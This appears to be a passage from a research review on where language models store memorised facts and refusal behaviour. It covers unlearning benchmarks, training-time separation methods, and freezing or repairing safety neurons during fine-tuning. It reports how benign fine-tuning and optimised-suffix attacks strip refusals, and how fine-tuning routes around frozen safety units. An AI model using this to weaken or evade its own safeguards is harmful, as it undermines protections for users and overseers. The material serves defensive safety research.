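An early benchmark of this kind comes from Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took 156 sentences from an existing dataset, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model, picked neurons at random, and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then measured

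recall = planted neurons that the method finds / all planted neurons

These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, when 1% of the feed-forward neurons held the sentence:

| Method | Basis of the score | Recall when selecting 1% of neurons | Recall when selecting 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learned switches, pushed towards fully on or off | 37% | 76% |
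| Slimming | Learned switches that can be partly on | 40% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as activations rise from zero | 13% | 27% |
| Activations | Size of activation times length of outgoing weights | 8% | 27% |
| Random choice | – | 1% | 5% |

Zhao and colleagues' shortcut computes the activation score for feed-forward neurons. When Chang and colleagues used this score to select as many neurons as they had planted, 92% of the selections were wrong. Removing neurons one at a time also did poorly, finding 11% of the planted neurons in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 34% for Hard Concrete. Chang and colleagues think Hard Concrete's learned switches work better because they take many neurons into account at once, which is a point in favour of searches like SafeSeek.

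Some of the errors may not be real, since a trained neuron may not contribute to the memory. When the team planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons, which makes idle ones less likely, Hard Concrete found 46% of the trained neurons by selecting the same number.

Chang and colleagues also tested 505 passages that the Pythia model had memorised in ordinary training. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage lowered accuracy on that passage by 58 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy on the other memorised passages by 15 points. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one postal address damaged recall of other addresses, and removal had similar effects among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method can't separate related passages or the model stores them in the same neurons. The tests with planted sentences don't show which, because each copy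 of the model held only one planted sentence.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues planted many pieces of information in the same model and used them to test unlearning, which is further training meant to delete specific knowledge. They wanted to know whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge or merely stops the model from expressing it. They built the test as follows:

1. They took 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset, with details such as email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence, and divided them into six groups.
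2. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, called its mask, with no weight in two masks. The input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks were not eligible.
3. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about the invented people. Text about a person changed only the weights in that group's mask, while ordinary text changed all weights.
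4. They trained the last two layers to answer questions, and kept the people whose details the model could then give correctly.
5. They marked three groups as data to forget and three as data to retain.

Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the details. To check that the masks left no obvious trace, the team trained a classifier to recognise masked weights. It scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

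They tested three published methods. SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and can change any weight. AlphaEdit rewrites feed-forward matrices in layers 4 to 8, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which uses the true masks. It raises the loss on the data to forget, lowers it on the data to retain, and changes only the weights in the three forget masks.

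Localisation precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget masks has a higher change score than a random weight outside them:

precision = P(s_inside > s_outside)

The score *s* reflects either how much unlearning changed the weight or how far it reversed the change made during planting. A precision of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For each method, Boglioni and colleagues report whichever version of the score gives the best result. The table shows their results for email addresses. "Forget" and "retain" are the shares of answer tokens the model still gets right, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

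| Model | Method | Precision | Forget (lower is better) | Retain | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63% | 59% | +0.1 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 37% | 98% | −1.5 |
| | SimNPO | 0.515 | 18% | 100% | −1.8 |
| | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 2% | 100% | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37% | 69% | +0.2 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 2% | 100% | −1.5 |
| | SimNPO | 0.512 | 10% | 100% | −28.8 |
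| | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 2% | 100% | −1.5 |

None of the published methods found the planted weights. Their precision was between 0.500 and 0.516 for all four kinds of detail. AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change only certain components, but they were no more precise within those components. OracleGrad's precision was high only because it was restricted to the planted weights. Notably, its simple training removed nearly all the unwanted answers with little harm to the model, while SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail.

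MemFlex, however, removed the email addresses from the 7B model as thoroughly as OracleGrad, with the same loss on MMLU, even though its precision was no better than chance. It did make the model less confident in the retained answers. Their average probability was close to zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad, although the model still ranked the right tokens first. So a model can stop giving an answer without any targeted change to the weights where it learned that answer.

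To test whether the information was really gone, the team trained the models again to answer questions about other people. They then asked up to 200 times about each of the 100 people the models were meant to forget, and counted a leak if the model gave the right detail even once. The models leaked many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

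Precise unlearning did not always have an advantage. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad, even though SimNPO's precision was barely above chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak details of the same people, which suggests that some items are hard to remove. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model overall, but Boglioni and colleagues don't know whether larger models are safer or their attack was too weak for the 7B model.

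### Whether it matters to hit the right weights

OracleGrad has the true masks, but it also differs from the competing methods in its training objective and in being able to change only 15% of the eligible weights. There is no control that applies the same training to a random 15%. Without one, OracleGrad's advantage could come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already run a similar comparison and found no benefit from knowing where the information was stored. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They trained all the weights on 90% of the questions, then taught the model the rest by changing only the outgoing weights of a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons. To make the model unlearn this second set of questions,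 they changed either those same neurons or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with four unlearning objectives and five random seeds, and measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention in two ways, for a total of 16 comparisons across the two models. The planted neurons had the better average in nine comparisons and the random ones in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. A smaller test with invented personal details showed no significant difference either (p = 0.44).

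Unlearning objectives depend only on the model's answers, which may give little guidance about how to change the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore tried training the neurons to restore the output that each feed-forward layer had before the planting. Randomly chosen neurons could do this about as well as the planted ones.

They also tested three methods, including MemFlex, that have to find the neurons without being given the answer. In both models, changing a random 10% of neurons gave a better trade-off than changing the 10% that any of these methods chose. The same pattern appeared when Wang and Veitch edited random attention heads and when Hase and colleagues edited facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

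The two planting experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting conclusions:

| | Boglioni and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted units | Single weights, 5% per group | Outgoing weights of 10% of feed-forward neurons |
| Planting | Mixed with ordinary text that changes all weights | A separate final stage, with all other weights frozen |
| Location of the data to retain | Separate masks | All weights, including those used for planting |
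| Comparison | True masks against other unlearning methods | True neurons against random neurons, with the same objective |
| Test of success | Answers, location of changes, recovery after training | Answers and retention only |

Where the retained data is stored matters because OracleGrad can't change the weights reserved for the people the model should remember. In Lee and colleagues' models, the planted neurons also help with the retained questions, so changing them may be as risky as changing any others. Real models are probably more like theirs in this respect.

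Training randomly chosen neurons could also cancel the planted knowledge without erasing it, and the model's answers would look the same. Further training might then undo the cancellation and restore the knowledge. The leaked email addresses fit this explanation, but the phone numbers and licences don't. A better test, which neither team ran, would apply the same objective to the planted weights and to an equal number of randomly chosen weights, then try to recover the knowledge in both cases.

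Some evidence comes from facts that models learned naturally, such as which sport an athlete plays. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes changing the layers where a model looks up a fact, rather than the later parts that turn it into an answer. If the fact remains in the model's activations, an attacker may find another way to extract it. The paper reports a "stark difference" in how well unlearning lasts, depending on how the components to change are chosen. So location may matter more for whether unlearning lasts than for whether it works at first.

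### Creating specialised units during training

If developers decide in advance where a model will learn something, they don't have to search for it later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way to do this. Training normally sends an error signal backwards through every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each connection by a factor *α* that depends on the training example:

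signal at v = Σ α_vu · (signal at u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every part *u* that receives the output of part *v*. Setting *α* to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Setting it to 0 on a connection stops the example from changing earlier parts of the network through that connection, but the whole network still contributes to the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and routed words from stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons, which they deleted afterwards. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed the topic more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. They attribute this to what they call absorption, in which extra neurons that have become good at predicting forest stories also help with the unlabelled ones, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn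 from. The method also worsened performance on other stories.

The separation was less clean in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so deletion alone was not selective. After brief retraining on web pages and two biology texts, the loss on biology texts was still 0.18 higher than before deletion, while the loss on web pages was only 0.03 higher.

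Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the target topic and uses three rules:

| Training text | While predicting | While updating |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Use all weights | Change only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as something else | Set the reserved weights to zero | Change only the other weights |
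| Unlabelled | Use all weights | Change all weights |

The rule for text labelled as something else teaches the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later should do less damage.

In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

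They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. After they deleted these units, the model performed worse on biology, at any given level of general performance, than models trained without the biology articles. This is possible because the remaining articles also contain some biology. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

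The removal was also hard to reverse. Further training on a mix of biology and other text took 350 steps to restore biology performance to the level of an ordinary model. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the target topic, recovery took only 50 steps. Recovery also took 350 steps for a model trained from the start without biology and all related subjects, so SGTM's removal was about as durable as never teaching the material.

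These models are very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the approach to an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. That model is still smaller than both LACUNA models.

### Changing only the model

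Knowledge may be hard to remove because it shares structure with other knowledge, wherever it is stored. Researchers call this entanglement. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, while *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept both the same and varied the model.

They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They then compared each model's final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles, without deleting the reserved weights. The two sets of activations were further apart in models trained with SGTM for longer, and the separation increased most between 40% and 60%.

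They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights. The table compares the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other knowledge in the most separated models, relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, especially for tokens the model predicts confidently | About a quarter |
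| RMU | Scrambles activations on biology | About a quarter |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Pushes all weights away from their original values while training on other text | About three quarters |

The effect was in the same direction for all three methods, but it was weak for weight divergence, where the standard errors overlapped. For RMU, the model with 20% SGTM was an exception, as it did about as well as the most separated models.

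Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It separates biology from other topics but also concentrates it in known weights, so the experiment can't fully distinguish the two effects. However, none of the methods was given the location of those weights, so the benefit didn't come from targeting them. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result. If separation is what limits the damage, knowing the location may add little in a model where the knowledge is entangled with everything else.

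### From planted facts to refusal

These experiments planted or isolated sentences, personal details, a language and school subjects, but not refusal, and a method that finds such things may have nothing comparable to find in a chat model. A driver's licence number is arbitrary and the model needs it for nothing else, whereas refusing a request depends on understanding it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, over half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. The planted information has a location because the researchers blocked every other weight from learning it, which ordinary safety training does not do. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary models may not store memories in one place.

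The same caution applies to failures on LACUNA, whose masks are random weights scattered across nearly the whole network. If safety training changes whole neurons or a few neighbouring layers, a method designed to find those might do better on refusal than on LACUNA. Chang and colleagues' two tests give some reason to trust planted data, because the methods ranked in much the same order on planted sentences as on naturally memorised passages. But both tests concern text that a model repeats word for word.

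## Freezing safety units while the rest of the model is fine-tuned

Freezing the safety units while fine-tuning the rest of the model tests whether refusal is localised in those units. If the model depends mainly on them to refuse, it should keep refusing after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, as did Li and Kim, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions.

### How much refusal a model loses without freezing

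The damage that freezing has to prevent varies widely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of two chat models on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Attack success on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 6% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training took only 25 updates, made in five passes through the data with batches of 20. General ability fell less, with MMLU scores dropping from 69% to 55% for the Llama model and from 74% to 70% for the Qwen model.

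Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably protect the model. After training on 256 extra refusals, the Llama model refused every test request, but fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples then raised attack success to 86%. With LoRA, attack success was only 2% after 100 examples but reached 45% after 5,000.

The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how often a model answers harmful requests. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, ranked harmless examples by whether their activations in one layer were more like those for harmful answers or those for refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. After training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, it answered 18.5%. It answered 39% after training on the 1,000 examples whose activations were most like those for harmful answers, and none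 after training on the 1,000 whose activations were least like them.

One theory is that a few examples cause most of the loss of safety because their gradients push the weights in directions that oppose it. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Attack success still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. Conflicting gradients therefore make the damage worse, but refusal can collapse even when there is little conflict.

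### The procedure

A freezing experiment has five steps:

1. Label the units in the original model.
2. During training, multiply the gradient of every weight by a mask, which is 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the others. To freeze a whole neuron, the mask has to cover both its incoming weights (a row of one matrix) and its outgoing weights (a column of the next).
3. Make sure that the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates, leaves the frozen weights alone.
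4. Train until the loss is as low as in an unfrozen run.
5. Test safety and utility in the original model, the unfrozen run and the frozen run.

The third step is easy to get wrong. AdamW, a common optimiser, updates a weight *w* roughly as follows:

w → w − η (g̃ + λw)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g̃* is a rescaled average of recent gradients, and *λ* is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Masking the gradient makes *g̃* zero but leaves the decay term, so a "frozen" weight still shrinks. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, it loses a millionth of its value at each step, or about 1% over 10,000 steps. If the researcher starts freezing partway through training, *g̃* also contains earlier gradients, which keep moving the weight for a while. Copying the original values back after every step solves both problems.

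LoRA needs separate treatment. The mask has to apply to the product of the matrices it adds, because that product changes the effective weights.

The fourth step matters because a model with fewer trainable weights usually learns more slowly. After the same number of updates, it might refuse more often only because it has learned less of the new task. Li and Kim doubled the number of passes through the data for their frozen runs, after which their training loss was as low as in the unfrozen runs or lower.

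### Two conflicting results

Wei and colleagues ranked individual weights by their safety scores, froze the highest-ranked ones, and trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. With 100 examples and nothing frozen, the attack success rate reached 94%. Freezing 48% of the weights made no difference, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing protects against only minor changes to the model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* also cites two studies in which freezing failed to preserve safety.

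Li and Kim trained on all of Alpaca, about 52,000 examples. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to HEx-PHI requests on a scale from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that received the worst score. This rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% without freezing, to 7.2% when they froze the safety units and the top 6% of shared units, and to 4.5% when they froze all the shared units. With 330 requests, the three final rates correspond to 53, 24 and 15 answers with the worst score.

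| | Wei and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Frozen units | Single weights with the highest safety scores | Safety neurons and channels, plus shared ones |
| Training data | 100 Alpaca examples | All of Alpaca |
| Main test | 100 AdvBench requests; any answer without a refusal phrase counts | 330 HEx-PHI requests; only answers with GPT-4's worst score count |
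| Nothing frozen | 94% | 16.1% |
| Small group frozen | 94% (10% of weights) | 7.2% (about 7% of units) |
| Large group frozen | 89% (67% of weights) | 4.5% (about 72% of units) |

The "6%" appears to mean 6% of all units, or about 7% with the safety units included. Li and Kim first trained for one epoch (a full pass through the data) with all the shared units frozen, so the result for this group isn't purely the effect of freezing 7% of the model.

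They ran the same experiment with other models and datasets. Dolly is another set of ordinary instructions, and GSM8K contains maths word problems. The last column gives the share of the increase in harmful answers that freezing prevented, first for the smaller frozen group and then for the larger one.

| Model | Training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety and top shared units frozen | Safety and all shared units frozen | Increase prevented |
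|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 56%, 73% |
| | Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 44%, 53% |
| | GSM8K | 0.3% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 51%, 55% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% | 18%, 22% |
| | Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% | 26%, 40% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% | 22%, 31% |
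| | GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% | 4%, 8% |

Freezing helped in every case, but it prevented about half or more of the damage only in Llama-2. The Llama-3 results are weaker than they look, because Li and Kim also froze the first 12 of the model's 32 blocks to save computing power, apparently in all the Llama-3 runs. Freezing both the safety units and all the shared units left less than 14% of the model's units trainable, but training those units still raised the harmful-answer rate from 3% to between 19% and 24%.

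The measured benefit also depends on the judge. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged 18.4% of Llama-2's HEx-PHI answers after training on Alpaca with nothing frozen, and 12.1% with the smaller group frozen. By this measure, freezing prevented 39% of the increase instead of 56%.

Li and Kim also tried three attacks on the Llama-2 model after training it on Alpaca. Attacks with optimised suffixes succeeded 33% of the time before training, 53% after training without freezing, and 40% after training with the smaller group frozen. The other two methods showed the same pattern.

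Freezing had little effect on general ability. Across ten benchmarks, the scores of the frozen and unfrozen Llama-2 models differed by at most about one point. After training on Dolly, the frozen Llama-3 model scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the unfrozen one (68% against 67%), although both were well below the original model's 76%.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Both teams used the same model, so its initial safety can't explain why their results differ. Poor initial safety may help to explain the weak results for Mistral, which gave the most harmful kind of answer to 19% of requests before any training.

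The judge can't explain the difference either. Li and Kim also tested their Llama-2 model on AdvBench and, much as Wei and colleagues did, counted answers without refusal phrases as successful attacks. Attack success was 5.3% without freezing, 3.0% with the smaller group frozen and 2.1% with the larger one. These figures are consistent with a test on all 520 AdvBench requests, including the 420 that Li and Kim used to score the units, so HEx-PHI is the fairer test of their method. But the main difference between the two studies was present before any units were frozen, with attack success at 94% in one and 5.3% in the other.

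The amount of training data is also an unlikely cause, since the model trained on far more examples was the safer one. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full training on 5,000 examples did about as much damage to Llama-3.1 as training on 100. Training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes are more likely causes. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes much of the damage to aggressive settings, and their own 25 updates used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Results on GSM8K differ similarly between studies. After ordinary training on it, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 41% of harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' test and 5.4% in Li and Kim's.

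Freezing may therefore protect against mild damage but not severe damage. Wei and colleagues' results support this. When they fine-tuned on only 10 examples, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with nothing frozen, 40% with 19% of the weights frozen, and 23% with 67% frozen. Freezing 67% of the weights prevented more than half of the damage, about as much as freezing did in Li and Kim's experiments on Llama-2. With 100 examples, it prevented only 5% of the damage.

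The share of the model that was frozen explains little by itself. The largest frozen group in each study contained around 70% of the units, but the studies' results were very different.

Li and Kim favour another explanation, that safety resides in whole neurons and freezing single weights is therefore too fine-grained. This is plausible because Wei and colleagues' method leaves some of each neuron's weights free to change. They rank weights row by row, and their frozen shares match what one would get by freezing the top 10% to 70% of every row in the matrices they scored, which contain 96% of the model's weights. Even in the most heavily frozen model, training could still change 30% of the weights in every row, or more than 1,200 in a row of 4,096, and so alter the neuron's output. Li and Kim instead fix all the weights of a frozen neuron.

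This doesn't show that unit size caused the conflict, because the training settings also differed. A direct test would freeze whole neurons under Wei and colleagues' settings and single weights under Li and Kim's. Neither team reports such a run. None of these freezing experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Whether it matters which units stay frozen

Freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can change it. To show that freezing the safety units in particular matters, researchers would also have to freeze an equal number of randomly chosen units in the same layers and train to the same loss, a control that Li and Kim do not report.

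They compare freezing with LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning, which all train only a small number of added weights. Adapters are small trainable modules added between the layers, and prefix tuning trains extra vectors placed before the input of each layer.

| Training method | Harmful-answer rate after Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and all shared units frozen | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.1% | 18.8% |
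| LoRA | 25.2% | 27.2% |
| Adapter | 26.4% | 27.9% |
| Prefix tuning | 24.8% | 26.5% |

Li and Kim conclude that freezing works because they identified the right units, not merely because they changed less of the model. The table shows that training few weights doesn't guarantee safety. But it can't isolate the effect of choosing particular units, because the methods differ in where they add weights and in their learning rates, which were 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 10⁻² for the other two. The Alpaca figures for all three come from Qi and colleagues' earlier experiments.

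LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning in Li and Kim's table, but Guo and colleagues found it far safer after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Their LoRA model also kept almost all of its MMLU score, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 14 points, so LoRA may have preserved refusal by changing the model less overall.

Adapter and prefix tuning leave every original weight unchanged, including those of the safety units, yet the models still became less safe than they did after full fine-tuning. Keeping the safety units' weights fixed is therefore not enough to preserve refusal.

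Li and Kim's appendix has a closer comparison, in which they froze neurons selected by Zhao and colleagues' method. They tried the original group, which was 0.4% of the neurons, and a larger group of 6.3%, which was close to the size of their own group. They also compared their method with SafeLayer, which freezes whole layers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, SafeLayer's developers recommend freezing blocks 6 to 14, which contain 28.1% of the weights. Li and Kim matched this percentage by freezing their safety units and more of the shared units. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

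| Frozen group | Share frozen | After Alpaca | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' neurons | 0.4% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' neurons, larger group | 6.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Li and Kim's units | About 7% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| SafeLayer's blocks | 28.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Li and Kim's units, larger group | 28.1% | 8.2% | 10.3% |

With about 7% of the model frozen, Li and Kim's selection had almost no advantage over Zhao and colleagues' on this test. After training on Alpaca, the difference was one answer out of 330. It was somewhat larger by GPT-4's average score and on AdvBench. With 28.1% frozen, Li and Kim's units did better than SafeLayer's blocks on every measure, although the gap after training on GSM8K was only five answers.

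Two methods that choose different neurons can therefore give nearly the same protection. Both groups may contain enough of the refusal mechanism, or freezing any group of that size may slow the damage. Freezing a random group of the same size would help to decide between these explanations, but that control is missing.

In their own method, RSN-Tune, Zhao and colleagues first find the safety neurons and then use Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", which the model needs for language in general. Before the model is trained on a new task, they train only the safety neurons outside the foundation group, using examples of refusals. The later training can change every weight, so RSN-Tune does not freeze the safety neurons, although Li and Kim describe it as freezing. The idea is that ordinary tasks will mostly change the foundation neurons, so refusal should last longer if it depends on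 other neurons.

After training on GSM8K, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 41% without this preparation and 26% with it. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, attack success was 36% before any training, and afterwards it was 79% without the preparation and 41% with it. Strengthening all the safety neurons, including those that overlapped with the foundation group, lowered attack success much less, to 38% on Llama and 72% on Mistral. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same in every case. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons outside the foundation group.

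### How a frozen unit can stop working

Freezing fixes a unit's weights but not its inputs. Consider a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and −1, and an output that pushes the model towards refusal:

output = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose *x₁* is high when a request is dangerous and *x₂* is high when it looks like an ordinary question. For one harmful request, the values might change as follows:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
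|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

Training the earlier layers has raised *x₂*, perhaps because every example in the new data was an ordinary question that deserved an answer. The neuron no longer contributes to refusal, although its weights haven't changed. The danger signal *x₁* hasn't changed either, so a probe trained on it could still detect that the request is harmful.

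Changes in later layers can have the same effect on the answer. Suppose the input stays at (2, 1), so the neuron still adds 1 to the score for refusing. If the score for complying was 0.5 and training raises it to 2, the model will comply anyway. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

Guo and colleagues found signs of this second kind of failure in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had first trained on about 10,000 refusals. They used the logit lens to convert the activations after each layer into scores for possible next words, then subtracted the highest compliance-word score from the highest refusal-word score. After they trained the model on 100 harmless examples, the refusal scores for harmful requests still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

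They also inserted the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model, which restored 97% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. This is weak evidence that the last layer caused the failure, because that layer's activations almost completely determine the next word. Inserting them would carry over nearly any behaviour, wherever in the network it arose.

Forcing the damaged model to begin its answers with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 60% to 2%. In the version trained on only 256 refusals, it reduced attack success from 86% to 35%. The weights stayed the same, so the models could still produce refusals but had mostly stopped beginning them on their own.

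Li and Kim's Llama-3 experiment also points to the later layers. If nothing in or before the first 12 blocks changes, the units there receive the same inputs as before for any given text, so the loss of refusal must come from changes in the remaining 20 blocks. SafeLayer has the opposite weakness, because the blocks before its frozen range can change and alter the frozen blocks' inputs.

A company could rule out both kinds of failure only by freezing everything that feeds into the safety units and everything that uses their output, which would leave little to train. Other methods therefore limit how training changes the model instead of which weights it can change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two of them. SaLoRA tries to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts, which addresses the problem of changed inputs more directly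 than freezing does. AsFT restricts each update to follow a direction associated with safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusal as a case of forgetting, and adapts methods developed to preserve a network's old skills while it learns new ones.

### Restoring damaged neurons afterwards

Another option is to let training change everything and repair the model afterwards. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for models trained with LoRA. In this paper, a "neuron" is a single entry in a LoRA matrix. The method has four steps.

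First, they make a reference model that is safer than the original. If *W₀* contains the LoRA weights after training on example answers and *W_a* the weights after further safety training, the reference weights are

W_e = W_a + β (W_a − W₀)

With *β* set to 0.9, this adds another 90% of the change made by the further safety training. Second, they find the entries that matter most for refusals, by default the top 20%. Third, after fine-tuning, they compare these entries with those in the reference model, layer by layer. Finally, they copy the reference values into some of the layers, favouring the layers that differ most. The repair itself needs no further training.

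They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, which they had made safe themselves. They then trained it on 1,000 examples from a task that involved judging whether film reviews were positive. The data were not all harmless, since 5% of the examples contained harmful material. This experiment included the control that Li and Kim's lacked, replacement at random locations:

| Entries replaced | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the task |
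|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Highest Wanda scores | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Highest SNIP scores | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| Yi and colleagues' selection | 20.4% | 96.2% |

Replacing random entries achieved 29% of the improvement, so the choice of entries accounts for most of it. This is better evidence for selecting units than any of the freezing experiments provide. Li, Su and colleagues found that this method chose very different entries when they changed the prompts, so a selection can evidently be useful even if it isn't stable across prompts.

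Part of the improvement comes from the strengthened reference values, which are safer than the values the model had before fine-tuning. In a test on a news-classification task, 44% of answers were unsafe after a repair that used the original values, compared with 30% after one that used the reference values. For a model whose initial safety training consisted only of example answers, the method reduced unsafe answers only slightly, from 53% to 47%.

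Retraining on refusals is a simple alternative to replacing neurons. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Most utility scores changed little, but one Llama model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 11 points. This repair doesn't require labelling individual units, so a method based on safety units would have to protect refusal better, or preserve more of the model's performance on the new task, to be worth the extra work.

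## Fine-tuning only the safety units or only the redundant ones

Researchers have also tried training only a chosen group of units and freezing the rest, the reverse of freezing chosen units to protect them. One strategy is to train the units that already support safe behaviour, so that the model refuses more reliably but keeps its general ability. The other is to train units that seem idle, where new behaviour should not displace anything.

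Both strategies can change a model's behaviour a great deal by training only a small part of it. It is less clear whether the choice of part matters. In one team's comparison, training random neurons worked almost as well as training the safety neurons.

### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues call their basic method SN-Tune. (RSN-Tune is the variant that avoids neurons needed for ordinary language.) It has three steps:

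1. Find the safety neurons (rows or columns of weight matrices), using 200 harmful requests. They hold about 0.5% of the model's weights.
2. Set the gradients of all other weights to zero.
3. Train for one epoch on 50 examples of refusals, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

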